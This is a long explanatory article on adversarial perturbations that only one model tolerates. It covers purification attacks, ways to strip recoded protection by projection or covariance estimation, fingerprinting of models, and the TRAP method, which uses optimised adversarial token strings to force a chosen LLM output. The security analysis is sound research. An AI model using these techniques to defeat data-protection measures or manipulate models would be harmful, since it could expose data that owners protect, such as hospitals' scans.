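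The results fit the larger perturbation better. Chen and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to CIFAR-10 pictures whose values run from 0 to 1, which is 20 dB on the ordinary scale. A ResNet-50 lost 32.46 percentage points of accuracy, a serious loss but far from a fall to chance. People and large commercial models can usually recognise a street through noise of that strength. A perturbation six times the full range would hide the street completely, as it did for GPT-5 and the others.

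A perturbation this large does not fit into an ordinary image file. If the owner clipped every value below black or above white, about 93 per cent of the colour values would change. The remaining perturbation would no longer lie in the insensitive subspace, so the authorised model would probably fail as well.

The owner could avoid this by releasing the normalised numbers themselves. At four bytes per number, a 224-by-224 colour picture would take about 600 kilobytes, and the company would have to skip its own resizing and normalisation.

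Another way is to scale the recoded values to fit between 0 and 255 and have the company reverse the scaling. If that range covered three standard deviations on either side of zero, each of the 256 levels would cover about 0.6 on the normalised scale, so the original picture would span only about seven levels. After the company reversed the scaling, rounding would leave an error of about 10 grey levels in the picture, which many classifiers tolerate.

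Wang and colleagues must have made ordinary image files for some tests, since they compressed recoded pictures as JPEGs. But most of their accuracy figures come from feeding numbers directly to a model, so an owner can't assume that a saved picture would work as well.

Recoding takes 0.11 milliseconds per picture, including the time to move the data to and from the graphics card, when pictures are handled one at a time. Wang and colleagues say on their project page that the method can process all of ImageNet "within seconds". At 0.11 milliseconds each, the 50,000 validation pictures would take 5.5 seconds, but the 1.28 million training pictures would take more than two minutes.

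### Would any noise do?

Noise this strong would probably break almost any classifier. Normalised pictures have a typical spread of about 1, so at 20 dB the perturbation is roughly 25 times as strong as the picture. A model equally sensitive to both would respond almost entirely to the noise. The method may therefore disrupt unauthorised models mainly because the perturbation is so large, while the choice of directions spares the authorised model.

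Wang and colleagues do not report how the five models perform with random noise of the same size, but comparing the results for a single model within a column of their tables is a partial substitute. On ImageNet, ViT-B scored 81.3 per cent with the perturbation made from its own insensitive directions and between 0.0 and 4.3 per cent with four others of the same PSNR. The same pattern holds in every column, so the authorised model keeps its accuracy because the perturbation is fitted to its weights, not just because the perturbation is mild or the model is unusually robust.

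The columns are weaker evidence of why the other models fail. When the noise is 25 times as strong as the picture, a very small misalignment is enough to make a model fail. In the two-dimensional example, rotating one model's directions by about 2 degrees would make the noise along its strong direction as large as the picture. Near-zero accuracy therefore does not show that two models' insensitive directions differ much.

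A proper control would test all five models on pictures with Gaussian noise spread over all directions, at the same RMSE as the recoding. If the subspace protects the authorised model, that model should fail too. If the unauthorised models fail because of the size of the noise, they should score about the same as they do on recoded pictures.

Random noise might even do more damage to other models than recoding does. If models trained on similar pictures are insensitive to some of the same directions, a perturbation confined to one model's insensitive directions will affect the others relatively little.

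Recoded noise also differs from ordinary random noise because it mixes a limited number of directions and, for some models, repeats the same pattern in every patch. A second control should use the same number of randomly chosen directions and the same repetition. Otherwise, a difference between recoding and random noise could come from the repetition instead of the subspace.

Both controls would need a range of strengths. At 20 dB, many unauthorised scores are already zero, so one kind of noise could be much more harmful than another without producing lower scores. Wang and colleagues varied the strength on ImageNet and found that unauthorised accuracy collapsed at around 20 to 25 dB. However, their unauthorised model in that test was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Such a network would not normally be able to sort even clean images into ImageNet's thousand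 classes, so it is uncertain where accuracy would collapse for a real rival model.

Chen and colleagues, a separate group, ran the control on the authorised model only. They added Gaussian noise and null-space noise at six strengths to CIFAR-10 pictures and measured how far a ResNet-50's outputs moved. Gaussian noise moved them by 0.12 at the lowest strength and 5.0 at the highest. Null-space noise never moved them by more than 0.00000000000001, which is the computer's rounding error. When no exact null direction was available, the least harmful direction moved the outputs by only 0.01 at the highest strength. This is good evidence that the choice of directions protects the authorised model.

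They offer much less evidence about other models. In one illustration, they took one null-space perturbation from a ResNet-50 and another from a ResNet-18, and magnified both by a factor of 16. Each perturbation left its own network's outputs unchanged but considerably changed the other's. They give no accuracy figures for this test. All the accuracy figures for unauthorised models come from the group that invented the recoding method.

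Chen and colleagues also made their altered pictures fit ordinary image files by adding a penalty for any pixel that went below black or above white. The resulting perturbation hides less of the picture. On one standard measure of visual similarity, the altered pictures were less like the originals than pictures with 20 dB Gaussian noise were, but on another they were more like them. An owner who wanted to release ordinary files could add the same penalty to the recoding method, but would then have to measure again how well other models classify the pictures. A ResNet-50 can still classify many pictures with 20 dB of Gaussian noise, so unauthorised models could score well above zero.

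## Can the perturbation be cleaned off, and what does resistance cost?

If purification removes the perturbation, a non-transferable adversarial example stops fooling its target, and a recoded picture becomes readable to every model. The two kinds of perturbation differ greatly in size, so they are vulnerable to different kinds of purification.

### Ways to clean a picture

The purifiers that need the least computation are ordinary image operations. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from those that change slowly across the block (low frequencies) to those that flip from pixel to pixel (high frequencies). It stores the high frequencies coarsely or drops them. Blurring a picture, or shrinking it and enlarging it again, has a similar effect. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*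 (2025) tested a typical set of these operations, including added noise, blur, JPEG, resizing and a network that sharpens pictures, on photographs protected against image generators. The protection withstood them.

A learned denoiser is a network trained on pairs of damaged and clean pictures. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) trains one on adversarial examples and their originals. The network learns how to move a damaged picture closer to the clean one, and applies the correction in small steps. This works best when the denoiser's owner knows which attack to expect.

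Generative purifiers need no examples of the attack. Most use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The purifier first adds Gaussian noise to the suspect picture:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sigma_t\, \varepsilon$$

Here ε is the noise, and the picture fades as α falls and σ rises. With enough noise, a perturbed picture and its clean original become almost indistinguishable, so removing the noise tends to produce a clean picture. But the noise also hides real detail, which the model has to replace with generated detail. Collaert and colleagues note that this lowers accuracy on unperturbed pictures.

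Projection removes whatever part of a picture lies along a chosen set of directions. It is exact and very fast, but the user has to know the directions.

Purifiers do much worse against an attacker who has planned for them. When Collaert and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier and the purifier, every purifier they tested, including their own, lost much of its protection. In *AMRM-Pure* (2026), the best purifier compared on ImageNet had only 36.87 per cent accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack.

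Researchers who test purifiers this way let the attacker respond to the purifier, but a data owner has to choose the perturbation first. Once the hospital has released its scans, other people can try new purifiers on them for years, and the hospital cannot alter the copies they hold.

### Why a selective perturbation may be fragile

The earlier three-pixel example suggests why avoiding transfer might make a perturbation easier to remove. Model A computes 2x₁ + x₂, model B computes 2x₁ + x₃, and every pixel in the clean picture is 1. Suppose a purifier blurs the picture by replacing each pixel with the average of all three. This leaves the clean picture unchanged, and both models still score it 3.

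| Perturbation | A's score | A's score after blurring | B's score | B's score after blurring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary attack on A | −1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Shared part removed | −1 | 1.67 | 3 | 1.67 |

After the blur, the ordinary attack keeps 60 per cent of its effect on A. The selective attack keeps only 33 per cent, because it lowers some pixels and raises another, and blurring averages these changes out. It also now affects B as much as A, so it is no longer selective.

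Studies of perturbation frequency suggest the same for real networks. *Universal, transferable and targeted adversarial attacks* (2019) found that low-frequency adversarial examples transferred better than high-frequency ones, and proposed that this is because they lie closer to natural pictures and so depend less on the exact shape of each model's class boundaries. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) tested an attack that repeatedly queries a model. Either JPEG compression at quality 75 or reducing each colour to eight levels stopped the ordinary version, but a low-frequency version usually succeeded against both. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that leading ImageNet defences of the time were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended models.

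If low-frequency perturbations both transfer and survive cleaning, a perturbation that avoids transfer may have to rely on the high frequencies that purifiers discard. However, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adversarial perturbations for an ordinary classifier contain more high-frequency content than natural images do, but are not confined to high frequencies. Removing high frequencies therefore does not make a model robust, and a selective perturbation could in principle use low ones.

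Attacks designed to survive diffusion purifiers give more direct evidence. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (Xue, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) changes PGD so that each step passes the picture through a diffusion purifier and then attacks the result. The resulting examples survived purification better than ordinary PGD examples and transferred better. Xue and colleagues argue that ordinary PGD moves a picture away from the range of natural pictures, so a purifier can easily remove the perturbation.

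Lei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner*, made perturbations that both transferred and survived cleaning, without running a diffusion model at every step. They used a classifier trained on noisy pictures, because they suspected that knowing how pictures look under noise was what helped. Their results and the earlier ones show that the two properties often rise together, but neither group was trying to prevent transfer. Someone who penalised transfer might still find a perturbation that survives cleaning.

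### Transfer between purifiers

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested eight purifiers, each in front of the same ResNet-50 classifier, with perturbations of at most 4/255 per pixel. The table shows how often the classifier was wrong.

| Purifier | Clean pictures | Ordinary PGD | Attack designed to survive purification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
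| None | 0% | 100% | 87.6% |
| Averaging filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG at quality 20 | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The last five purifiers use diffusion models. After DiffPure, images perturbed with ordinary PGD caused few more errors than purified clean images. At this size, ordinary PGD examples that always fooled the ResNet-50 fooled three classifiers of other designs only 1.4 to 3.6 per cent of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations neither transferred well nor survived purification well, which fits the expected pattern.

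For the last column, Wang, Zheng and colleagues optimised each perturbation through a short diffusion purifier that was not one of the eight. That purifier adds random noise, so they averaged the loss over five runs at every step. The perturbations still worked after purification by each of the eight.

The perturbations' success depended on the choice of practice purifier. Those built through the averaging filter always worked against that filter, but only 7.4 per cent of the time against DiffPure. The stronger method took 2.3 minutes per picture, so 10,000 pictures would take about 16 days if processed one after another on the same equipment.

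These results do not show whether a perturbation can survive purification without transferring to other classifiers, because Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested only one classifier, a ResNet-50. The perturbations carried over from one purifier to another, but they might still exploit a quirk of that particular model.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured both properties and found a partial exception. The attack changes a picture so that a model's confidence no longer distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. The perturbations lowered AUROC by 0.444 to 0.760 on the model under attack but by at most 0.051 on other models, so they hardly transferred.

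JPEG compression at quality 50 was the strongest of five purifiers that need little compute, but it still let an attacker move the confidence measure over 38 to 76 per cent of the original range. It also corrupted 3 to 36 per cent of the model's own answers. A perturbation can therefore be highly specific to one model and still partly survive JPEG, at least when the aim is to distort confidence. The surviving share might be smaller with a stronger purifier, or larger if the attacker planned for JPEG.

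None of these studies combined Nakkiran's ensemble penalty with an attack built through a purifier, which would be the most direct test of whether examples can survive purification without transferring to other models. The two goals would be compatible if the resulting examples still fooled their target after purification but did not fool unseen classifiers. If better survival always brought more transfer, anyone using these examples would have to choose between the two.

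### Compressing and cropping recoded pictures

In the recoded pictures of Wang, Ma and colleagues, the noise is about 25 times as strong as the picture. A diffusion purifier would have to add enough noise to mask the perturbation, which would mask the picture too. General-purpose purifiers will probably fail, although Wang, Ma and colleagues did not test any generative ones.

Cropping and JPEG compression were tested on CIFAR-10 pictures recoded for ViT-B. After random crops of 10 to 40 per cent, the authorised model's accuracy stayed within 1 to 3 percentage points of its clean level. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced that accuracy to 68.4 per cent. Unauthorised models stayed at chance accuracy in both tests.

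JPEG compression did not help outsiders, but it lowered the authorised model's score by about 30 points, because its rounding errors spread over all directions, including those to which the authorised model is sensitive. A hospital would have to make sure that no storage system or messaging service recompressed its scans on the way to the company.

The cropping result is harder to interpret because the recoding pattern has to line up with ViT-B's patches. Removing five columns from the left of the image shifts the pattern by five pixels within each patch, and ViT-B may then be sensitive to it. Resizing the crop to full size would also stretch the pattern. The high accuracy would make more sense if the crops kept the patches aligned or blanked out part of the image without moving the rest.

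### Training a network to restore the picture

Wang, Ma and colleagues also trained SR-ResNet, a network designed to sharpen pictures, to undo the recoding. They trained one version on pairs of recoded and clean pictures. They trained the other only on recoded pictures, to predict one noisy version of a picture from another, which can work because random noise tends to average out. They measured success by PSNR, where higher is better.

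| Kind of noise | Before | Trained on noisy pairs | Trained with clean pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 dB | 33.5 dB | 35.9 dB |
| Recoding | 10.2 dB | 10.5 dB | 10.9 dB |
| Recoding, attacker can read the model's weights | 10.7 dB | 10.8 dB | 11.1 dB |

The network removed about 99 per cent of the squared error from Gaussian noise, but at most 15 per cent from recoding. The comparison is uneven because the recoding noise began with more than three times as much squared error, but a gain of 0.7 dB is still very small.

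The last row suggests that the results reflect SR-ResNet's limits more than the difficulty of recoding. Someone who can read the authorised model's weights can compute the insensitive subspace and, as the algebra below shows, remove the entire perturbation with one matrix multiplication, yet SR-ResNet gained only 0.4 dB in that setting. Its failure in the other two tests is therefore weak evidence that no easy method exists. SR-ResNet may do poorly partly because it applies the same filters at every pixel, whereas the right correction depends on a pixel's position within its patch.

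### Attackers who retrain their models

In their most demanding test, Wang, Ma and colleagues simulated an attacker who trains other models on the recoded pictures instead of trying to restore them. They recoded CIFAR-10 training pictures for an authorised ViT-B, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned five other models on them. This gave the attacker as much labelled, recoded data as they could use, which few real attackers would have.

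| Attacker's model | Before fine-tuning | After three passes through the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| ViT-B | 10.9% | 10.7% |
| SwinV2-T | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| DeiT-B | 13.8% | 10.9% |
| MambaVision-T | 10.9% | 11.2% |

Longer training did not help: a ViT-B attacker scored 10.7 per cent after 30 passes, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. A larger model, ViT-L, scored 10.3 per cent. The authorised ViT-B scored 96.2 per cent in the same evaluation.

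The authorised model is a ViT-B that classifies 96.2 per cent of the recoded pictures correctly. The attacker's ViT-B has the same design, so it could match that accuracy with the same weights. The test shows only that this kind of fine-tuning, from this starting point, did not produce those weights or any others that worked.

The strength of the perturbation may explain why. An attacker's first layer has to suppress it almost completely before the rest of the network gets a usable signal. Removing half of it still leaves noise about 12 times as strong as the picture, and accuracy barely improves. Training relies on small improvements to guide it, and there may have been almost none.

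The attackers' accuracy on their own training pictures would help to distinguish between two explanations. If it was high, the attackers memorised the pictures without learning to ignore the noise. If it was also near 10 per cent, training failed from the start, and someone who first removed most of the noise by another method might do far better.

### Projecting the perturbation out

Anyone who knows the insensitive subspace can remove the noise exactly. A recoded picture is x̃ = x + Vz, where V holds the k insensitive directions and z the random numbers. Because the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, VᵀV is the identity matrix I, which leaves any list unchanged. Now define the projection P = I − VVᵀ and apply it to the recoded picture:

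$$P\tilde{x} = x - VV^\top x + Vz - V(V^\top V)z = x - VV^\top x$$

The two terms containing z cancel, so the attacker does not need to know z, and the owner gains nothing by making z larger or using a different z for each picture.

For example, suppose the authorised layer computes x₁ + x₂, so its insensitive direction is (1, −1)/√2. A picture with pixels 0.6 and 0.4 becomes 50.6 and −49.6 after the owner adds 50 to the first and subtracts 50 from the second. The projection replaces both pixels with their average, 0.5, which removes the perturbation but also the original difference of 0.2 between the pixels.

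The attacker loses VVᵀx, the part of the clean picture that lay inside the subspace. This can be a large share of the dimensions. In ViT-base with 32-pixel patches, 2,304 of the 3,072 directions are null, so projection would remove three quarters of the dimensions. But the loss can't matter much for the diagnosis, because the authorised model makes its own diagnosis while hardly responding to that part of the picture. Removing it changes the output of that model's first layer by at most τ times the length of the removed part, and not at all if the directions are exactly null.

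Another model may rely on some of the missing detail and so make more mistakes than on clean pictures. Its owner could fine-tune it on projected pictures to reduce these mistakes. An attacker can instead build the projection into the model by changing only its first layer. If that layer has weights W′ and takes the same patches, replacing W′ with W′P removes the perturbation without changing the size of the matrix.

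Wang, Ma and colleagues accept that an attacker who estimates the subspace could use projection, or train a model to be insensitive along the same directions. They expect either attack to restore some accuracy, but not necessarily all of it. They report no test of either, which would be the best evidence of how much accuracy an outsider could recover.

### Learning the subspace from released pictures

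The owner keeps V secret, but every recoded picture contains a random sample from its columns. The following argument is inferred from the published method, and Wang, Ma and colleagues did not test it.

If z is independent of the picture and each of its entries has variance σ², the covariance of many recoded patches is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde{x}) = \mathrm{Cov}(x) + \sigma^2 VV^\top$$

Recoding adds variance σ² along every insensitive direction and none along the others. With enough samples, an attacker can use the covariance of the released patches to look for directions in which they vary unusually strongly. The attacker needs no labels, clean copies or access to the authorised model.

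Strong perturbations make the insensitive subspace easier to find. At 20 dB on normalised inputs, the noise has an average variance of about 650 per colour value, compared with about 1 for the picture. If an owner confines the noise to 384 of the 768 directions in a ViT-B patch, its variance along each of them doubles to about 1,300. The clean patch has a total variance of only about 768 across all directions, so it can't vary as much along any one direction as the noise does along each of its 384. The 384 directions of greatest variation in the perturbed patches should therefore lie close to the insensitive subspace.

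An owner could weaken the noise to make the subspace harder to see, but then other models could read the pictures more easily. The attacker could also subtract the covariance of similar public pictures, which would make even fairly weak noise stand out.

The attacker needs at least as many independent samples of z as there are directions, and preferably several times as many. A hospital that releases thousands of scans would provide enough. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that owners could vary the directions, the strength and the random codes between releases. But the perturbations would all still come from the same model's insensitive subspace, so an attacker who collects several releases can still learn the whole subspace.

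The covariance argument applies less cleanly to ResNet-50, because each of its overlapping windows mixes pieces of several patterns.

### The same pattern in every patch

Repeating one perturbation in every patch, as Wang, Ma and colleagues do for models with separate patches, may create a simpler weakness, although again this is an inference and they did not test it. If every patch contains the same δ, subtracting one patch from another cancels it:

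$$\tilde{x}_i - \tilde{x}_j = (x_i + \delta) - (x_j + \delta) = x_i - x_j$$

An attacker could average all the patches in a picture and subtract that average from each one. For example, if three clean patches of two pixels each are (1, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 5), adding (50, −50) to each gives the recoded patches (51, −48), (53, −48) and (52, −45). Their average is (52, −47), and subtracting it leaves (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (0, 2). The clean patches give the same result when the attacker subtracts their average, (2, 3).

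The attacker would lose only the average clean patch, which is 768 of the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224-pixel picture with 196 patches, or about 0.5 per cent. That patch contains the picture's overall brightness and colour, which the attacker could replace with typical values for that kind of scan. The method would work on a single picture without any knowledge of the subspace. Rounding or clipping would leave some error, but the released numbers have to be fairly precise for the authorised model to work.

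Because δ repeats across all 196 patches, an attacker estimating the subspace can average the patches to blur the picture content and see δ more clearly. But each picture then provides only one independent sample, so the attacker would need at least 384 pictures to find 384 directions.

The owner could draw a new z for each patch, and Theorem 1 would still apply to every patch separately. Subtracting the average patch would then no longer work, but the other attack would become easier because each picture would provide 196 samples instead of one. Two pictures would provide 392, more than the number of directions. The samples would be noisier, and the attacker would probably want many more, but a modest number of released pictures could be enough.

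### When clean copies leak

An attacker's task is easier still with pairs of clean and protected pictures. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied how much a few such pairs can weaken protections that anyone can apply through a public tool. An attacker who has some unprotected pictures of the right kind can create pairs by running them through the tool, then use the pairs to train a network to reverse the protection on other pictures.

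They tested this on unlearnable examples, which are training pictures with added noise. A classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures scored 94.0 per cent. Nine different protections reduced this to between 9.5 and 23.8 per cent. With 500 leaked pairs, the attack restored accuracy to between 93.3 and 94.1 per cent for seven of the nine, and to 84.3 and 86.8 per cent for the other two. With 4,000 pairs, it restored accuracy to at least 92.9 per cent for all nine.

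Pairs were much more useful than clean pictures alone. An earlier purifier used a diffusion model trained on 50,000 unprotected pictures, but restored accuracy to only 87.9–91.4 per cent. On a collection of faces, three protections had cut accuracy from 87.8 per cent to about 2 or 3 per cent, and 500 pairs were enough to restore it to 82.5–87.8 per cent.

Even fewer pairs can be enough when the target is narrow, such as one artist's work. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested this on Glaze and Mist, two tools that protect an artist's paintings from imitation by image generators. With five or ten leaked pairs, they cleaned 20 other protected paintings by the same artist. A generator trained on the cleaned paintings no longer produced the distorted patterns caused by the protection.

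They did not test the attack on recoded data, whose perturbations are far larger than those in their experiments. The SR-ResNet test above also used pairs of clean and recoded pictures, and it failed. But an attacker with pairs does not have to train a network, because subtracting a clean picture from its recoded version gives the perturbation δ = Vz, a vector in the secret subspace. For a model with separate patches, k such vectors from independent recodings are generally enough to determine all k directions, apart from rounding errors. The attacker could then project the perturbation out of every other picture recoded with those directions.

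The hospital might leak pairs without noticing. A journal article could include the unaltered version of a scan that the hospital had already released in recoded form, or a former partner could still hold clean copies from an earlier project. Wang, Ma and colleagues also suggest running the recoding as a gateway that processes pictures before storage or sharing. If outsiders could send their own pictures through that gateway and see the results, they could make as many pairs as they needed. Wang, Lu and colleagues recommend that protection services check who owns the data, and a hospital's gateway would need a similar check on every picture it accepts.

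## Can a non-transferable example identify a model?

A customer who uses a model over the internet sees only its name and its answers. A hospital may want to check that an online scan-reading service runs the model the hospital licensed before relying on it for patients. It can send the owner's fingerprints to the service and count how many answers match the expected ones. Owners can use the same test to look for stolen copies.

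Services sometimes misstate which model they run. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial services that resell access to well-known commercial models. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services. They tested 24 models offered by three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

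The need for an example to keep working after the model is pruned or fine-tuned conflicts with uniqueness, the requirement that independently trained models do not give the expected answer. An adversarial example that barely crosses the boundary between two classes depends on a fine detail of one model, but a small change to the weights can move the boundary back past it. An example far beyond the boundary survives such changes, but it may also cross other models' boundaries.

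### Characteristic examples

Wang, Wang and colleagues use a separate technique for each requirement. They start from a random image and run PGD until the network assigns it a randomly chosen class, such as "strawberry". To keep that classification after pruning, they add a little random noise to the network's weights while computing the gradients. An image that is assigned the chosen class by many slightly altered versions of the network is more likely to be assigned it by a pruned one.

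A high-pass filter applied after each step is meant to reduce transfer by removing the low frequencies, which tend to transfer best and which classifiers respond to most strongly. Each pattern in the image has a horizontal and a vertical frequency number, and the filter deletes patterns whose two numbers add up to 20 or less. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, this removes only about 0.4 per cent of the patterns.

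The experiment tested 100 fingerprints made for VGG-16 on pruned copies of that network and on VGG-19, a separate network with a closely related design. In the table, each uniqueness score is the difference between a pruned copy's result and VGG-19's.

| Method | Weight noise | VGG-19 matches | Copy with 40% pruned matches | Score | Copy with 80% pruned matches | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
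| PGD alone | 0 | 47% | 60% | +13 | 25% | −22 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 60% | 90% | +30 | 60% | 0 |
| Filter | 0 | 16% | 69% | +53 | 29% | +13 |
| Noise and filter | 0.001 | 24% | 89% | +65 | 56% | +32 |
| Noise and filter | 0.003 | 75% | 100% | +25 | 98% | +23 |
| Noise and filter | 0.007 | 98% | 100% | +2 | 100% | +2 |

Noise helps the fingerprints survive, but it also makes them transfer to other models. At a noise level of 0.007, every fingerprint survives pruning, but VGG-19 gives 98 per cent of the expected answers, so the test barely distinguishes a copy from an unrelated model. The fingerprints probably transfer because an image that works across such varied weights has to rely on features that other good classifiers share. With PGD alone, the score at 80 per cent pruning is negative, which means VGG-19 looks more like the original than the pruned copy does.

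The score does not show how the two percentages behind it compare with an owner's threshold for accusing someone. In a second test, on CIFAR-10, the other models were 20 networks with the same architecture as the original but different starting weights. The best setting scored +49 at 80 per cent pruning, because the pruned copies gave every expected answer and the other networks gave 51 per cent of them on average. A safe threshold has to be above the highest match rate among the 20, which must be at least 51 per cent.

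Wang, Wang and colleagues tested pruning but not fine-tuning. They tried eight fingerprints made with an older method for detecting tampering, and pruned copies gave only 0.04 per cent of the expected answers. Those fingerprints might suit a hospital checking that it has exactly the model it approved, but not an owner looking for stolen copies.

### How far past the boundary?

With characteristic examples, the owner has to find a good noise level by trial and error. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to calculate how far beyond the boundary a fingerprint should lie. Its method, AnaFP, starts from a training picture x that the protected model classifies with a large logit margin, since other models will probably classify it correctly too. The Carlini–Wagner attack then finds the shortest perturbation δ that changes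 the protected model's answer. AnaFP multiplies δ by a stretch factor s > 1. The fingerprint is x + sδ together with the class the protected model gives it.

An independent model should still give the picture its original class, so these fingerprints fully meet the definition of non-transferable adversarial examples. Nakkiran used other networks to choose the direction of a perturbation, whereas AnaFP uses them only to choose its length.

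There is a lower bound on s because the example must still work after changes to the model. The lead is the protected model's logit for the new class minus its logit for the original class, so it is zero at the boundary. The shortest path to a boundary meets it at a right angle, so δ points in the direction that increases the lead fastest. If c is the length of the lead's gradient at the boundary, then moving a further (s − 1)‖δ‖ increases the lead to about c(s − 1)‖δ‖.

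Suppose that pruning or fine-tuning shifts each logit by at most ε. In the worst case, the new class loses ε and the original class gains ε, so the lead shrinks by 2ε. The new class stays ahead of the original if

$$c(s-1)\|\delta\| > 2\varepsilon, \quad \text{or} \quad s > 1 + \frac{2\varepsilon}{c\|\delta\|}$$

The upper bound comes from uniqueness. Let m be the smallest logit margin that any independent model has on the original picture. Let L be a Lipschitz constant, which here means that an independent model's logits move by at most L for each unit of change in the picture. The fingerprint is s‖δ‖ away from the picture, so no logit moves by more than Ls‖δ‖, and the margin shrinks by at most twice that. The independent model keeps its original answer if

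$$2Ls\|\delta\| < m, \quad \text{or} \quad s < \frac{m}{2L\|\delta\|}$$

For example, suppose the logit shift ε is 0.5, the gradient length c is 4, the perturbation length ‖δ‖ is 0.5, the margin m is 6 and the Lipschitz constant L is 2. Then s must be more than 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 and less than 6/2 = 3. AnaFP searches for the value farthest from both limits, which is 2.25. At that value, the protected model's lead is about 2.5, and at least 1.5 of it remains after the worst permitted modification. An independent model's margin starts at 6 and stays at or above 1.5.

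If modifications can shift the logits by 2 instead of 0.5, the lower bound rises to 3, which is also the upper bound. No value lies between them, so AnaFP discards the picture and tries another.

The upper bound is stricter than it needs to be. It allows for the margin shrinking by twice the distance the logits move, but as in the earlier argument about recoded scans, the margin shrinks by at most √2 times that distance. Using √2 would raise the upper limit in this example to about 4.24 and make the discarded picture usable.

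The lower bound has the opposite problem. It assumes the gradient stays the same beyond the boundary, which is only approximately true. It also compares only the new class with the original one, so a modified copy could satisfy the bound and still predict a third class.

### Estimating the bounds

The values of ε, m and L are supposed to cover every possible copy and every independent model. Nobody can test all of these, so Yang and colleagues estimate the values from six modified copies and six independently trained models. If they used the worst values in these groups, few or no pictures would qualify, so they relax the requirements. A setting of 0.1/0.9, for example, uses a margin that about a tenth of the independent models fall below and a Lipschitz constant that about a tenth exceed.

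The measure of success is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen copy matches more fingerprints than a randomly chosen independent model. A perfect test scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Setting for margin/Lipschitz constant | Valid fingerprints | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1/0.9 | 0 | – |
| 0.2/0.8 | 0 | – |
| 0.3/0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
| 0.5/0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.7/0.3 | 228 | 0.951 |
| 0.9/0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

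The main CIFAR-10 experiment used 0.5/0.5, which takes the median of each value. About half of the sampled independent models therefore have a smaller margin than the formula assumes, and its guarantee does not cover them. At this setting, the bounds help choose promising fingerprints, but the evidence that the fingerprints identify copies comes from the experiments.

For those experiments, Yang and colleagues used 120 modified copies of a ResNet-18 and 120 independent models, none of which they had used to estimate the bounds. AnaFP's overall AUC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10 was the highest of the seven methods they compared, and the next best scored 0.878. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it scored 0.893. The results depended heavily on how the copier had changed the model:

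| Change to the copy | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pruning | 1.000 | 0.963 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.954 |
| Adversarial training | 0.983 | 0.930 |
| Distillation | 0.756 | 0.596 |
| Pruning, then distillation | 0.689 | 0.574 |

Fine-tuning hardly affects the test, but distillation makes it much less reliable. A distilled copy is a new network, so its decision boundaries may differ from the original's. At one threshold on CIFAR-10, AnaFP caught 80 per cent of distilled copies but also flagged 22 per cent of independent models. This weakness is serious because a thief who can only query a model cannot copy its weights and would have to use something like distillation.

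### Prompts that identify a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each choice of token resembles a classification, so an owner can search for a prompt that makes one model give a chosen answer. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) asked models for a random four-digit number and added a string of seemingly meaningless tokens to the request. Guided by gradients, they repeatedly replaced tokens in the string until the target model gave a number they had picked in advance.

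Llama-2-7B-chat gave the set number 95.2 per cent of the time, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent for other models. With five digits, false positives fell to 0.001 per cent, but the target model gave the right number only 76.8 per cent of the time. The string must also not hint at the answer. A string containing "forty seven" and "XIII" led a different model to answer 4713, so Gubri and colleagues banned digits and 445 words associated with numbers.

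TRAP is meant to recognise one exact model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) aims to recognise modified versions too. Each of its 300 prompts makes the original model slightly more likely to output one of two chosen tokens than the other, and unlikely to output anything else. The near-tie makes this bias distinctive, and suppressing other tokens makes it more likely to survive changes to the model. A tester sends each prompt 100 times, notes which of the two tokens appears more often, and counts how many of these results match the original model's.

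Hu and colleagues tested versions of five models modified by further training or by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. They recognised 81 to 98 per cent of these versions and wrongly matched at most 1.5 per cent of unrelated models. In the same kind of test on Llama-3-8B, TRAP wrongly matched at least half of the unrelated models.

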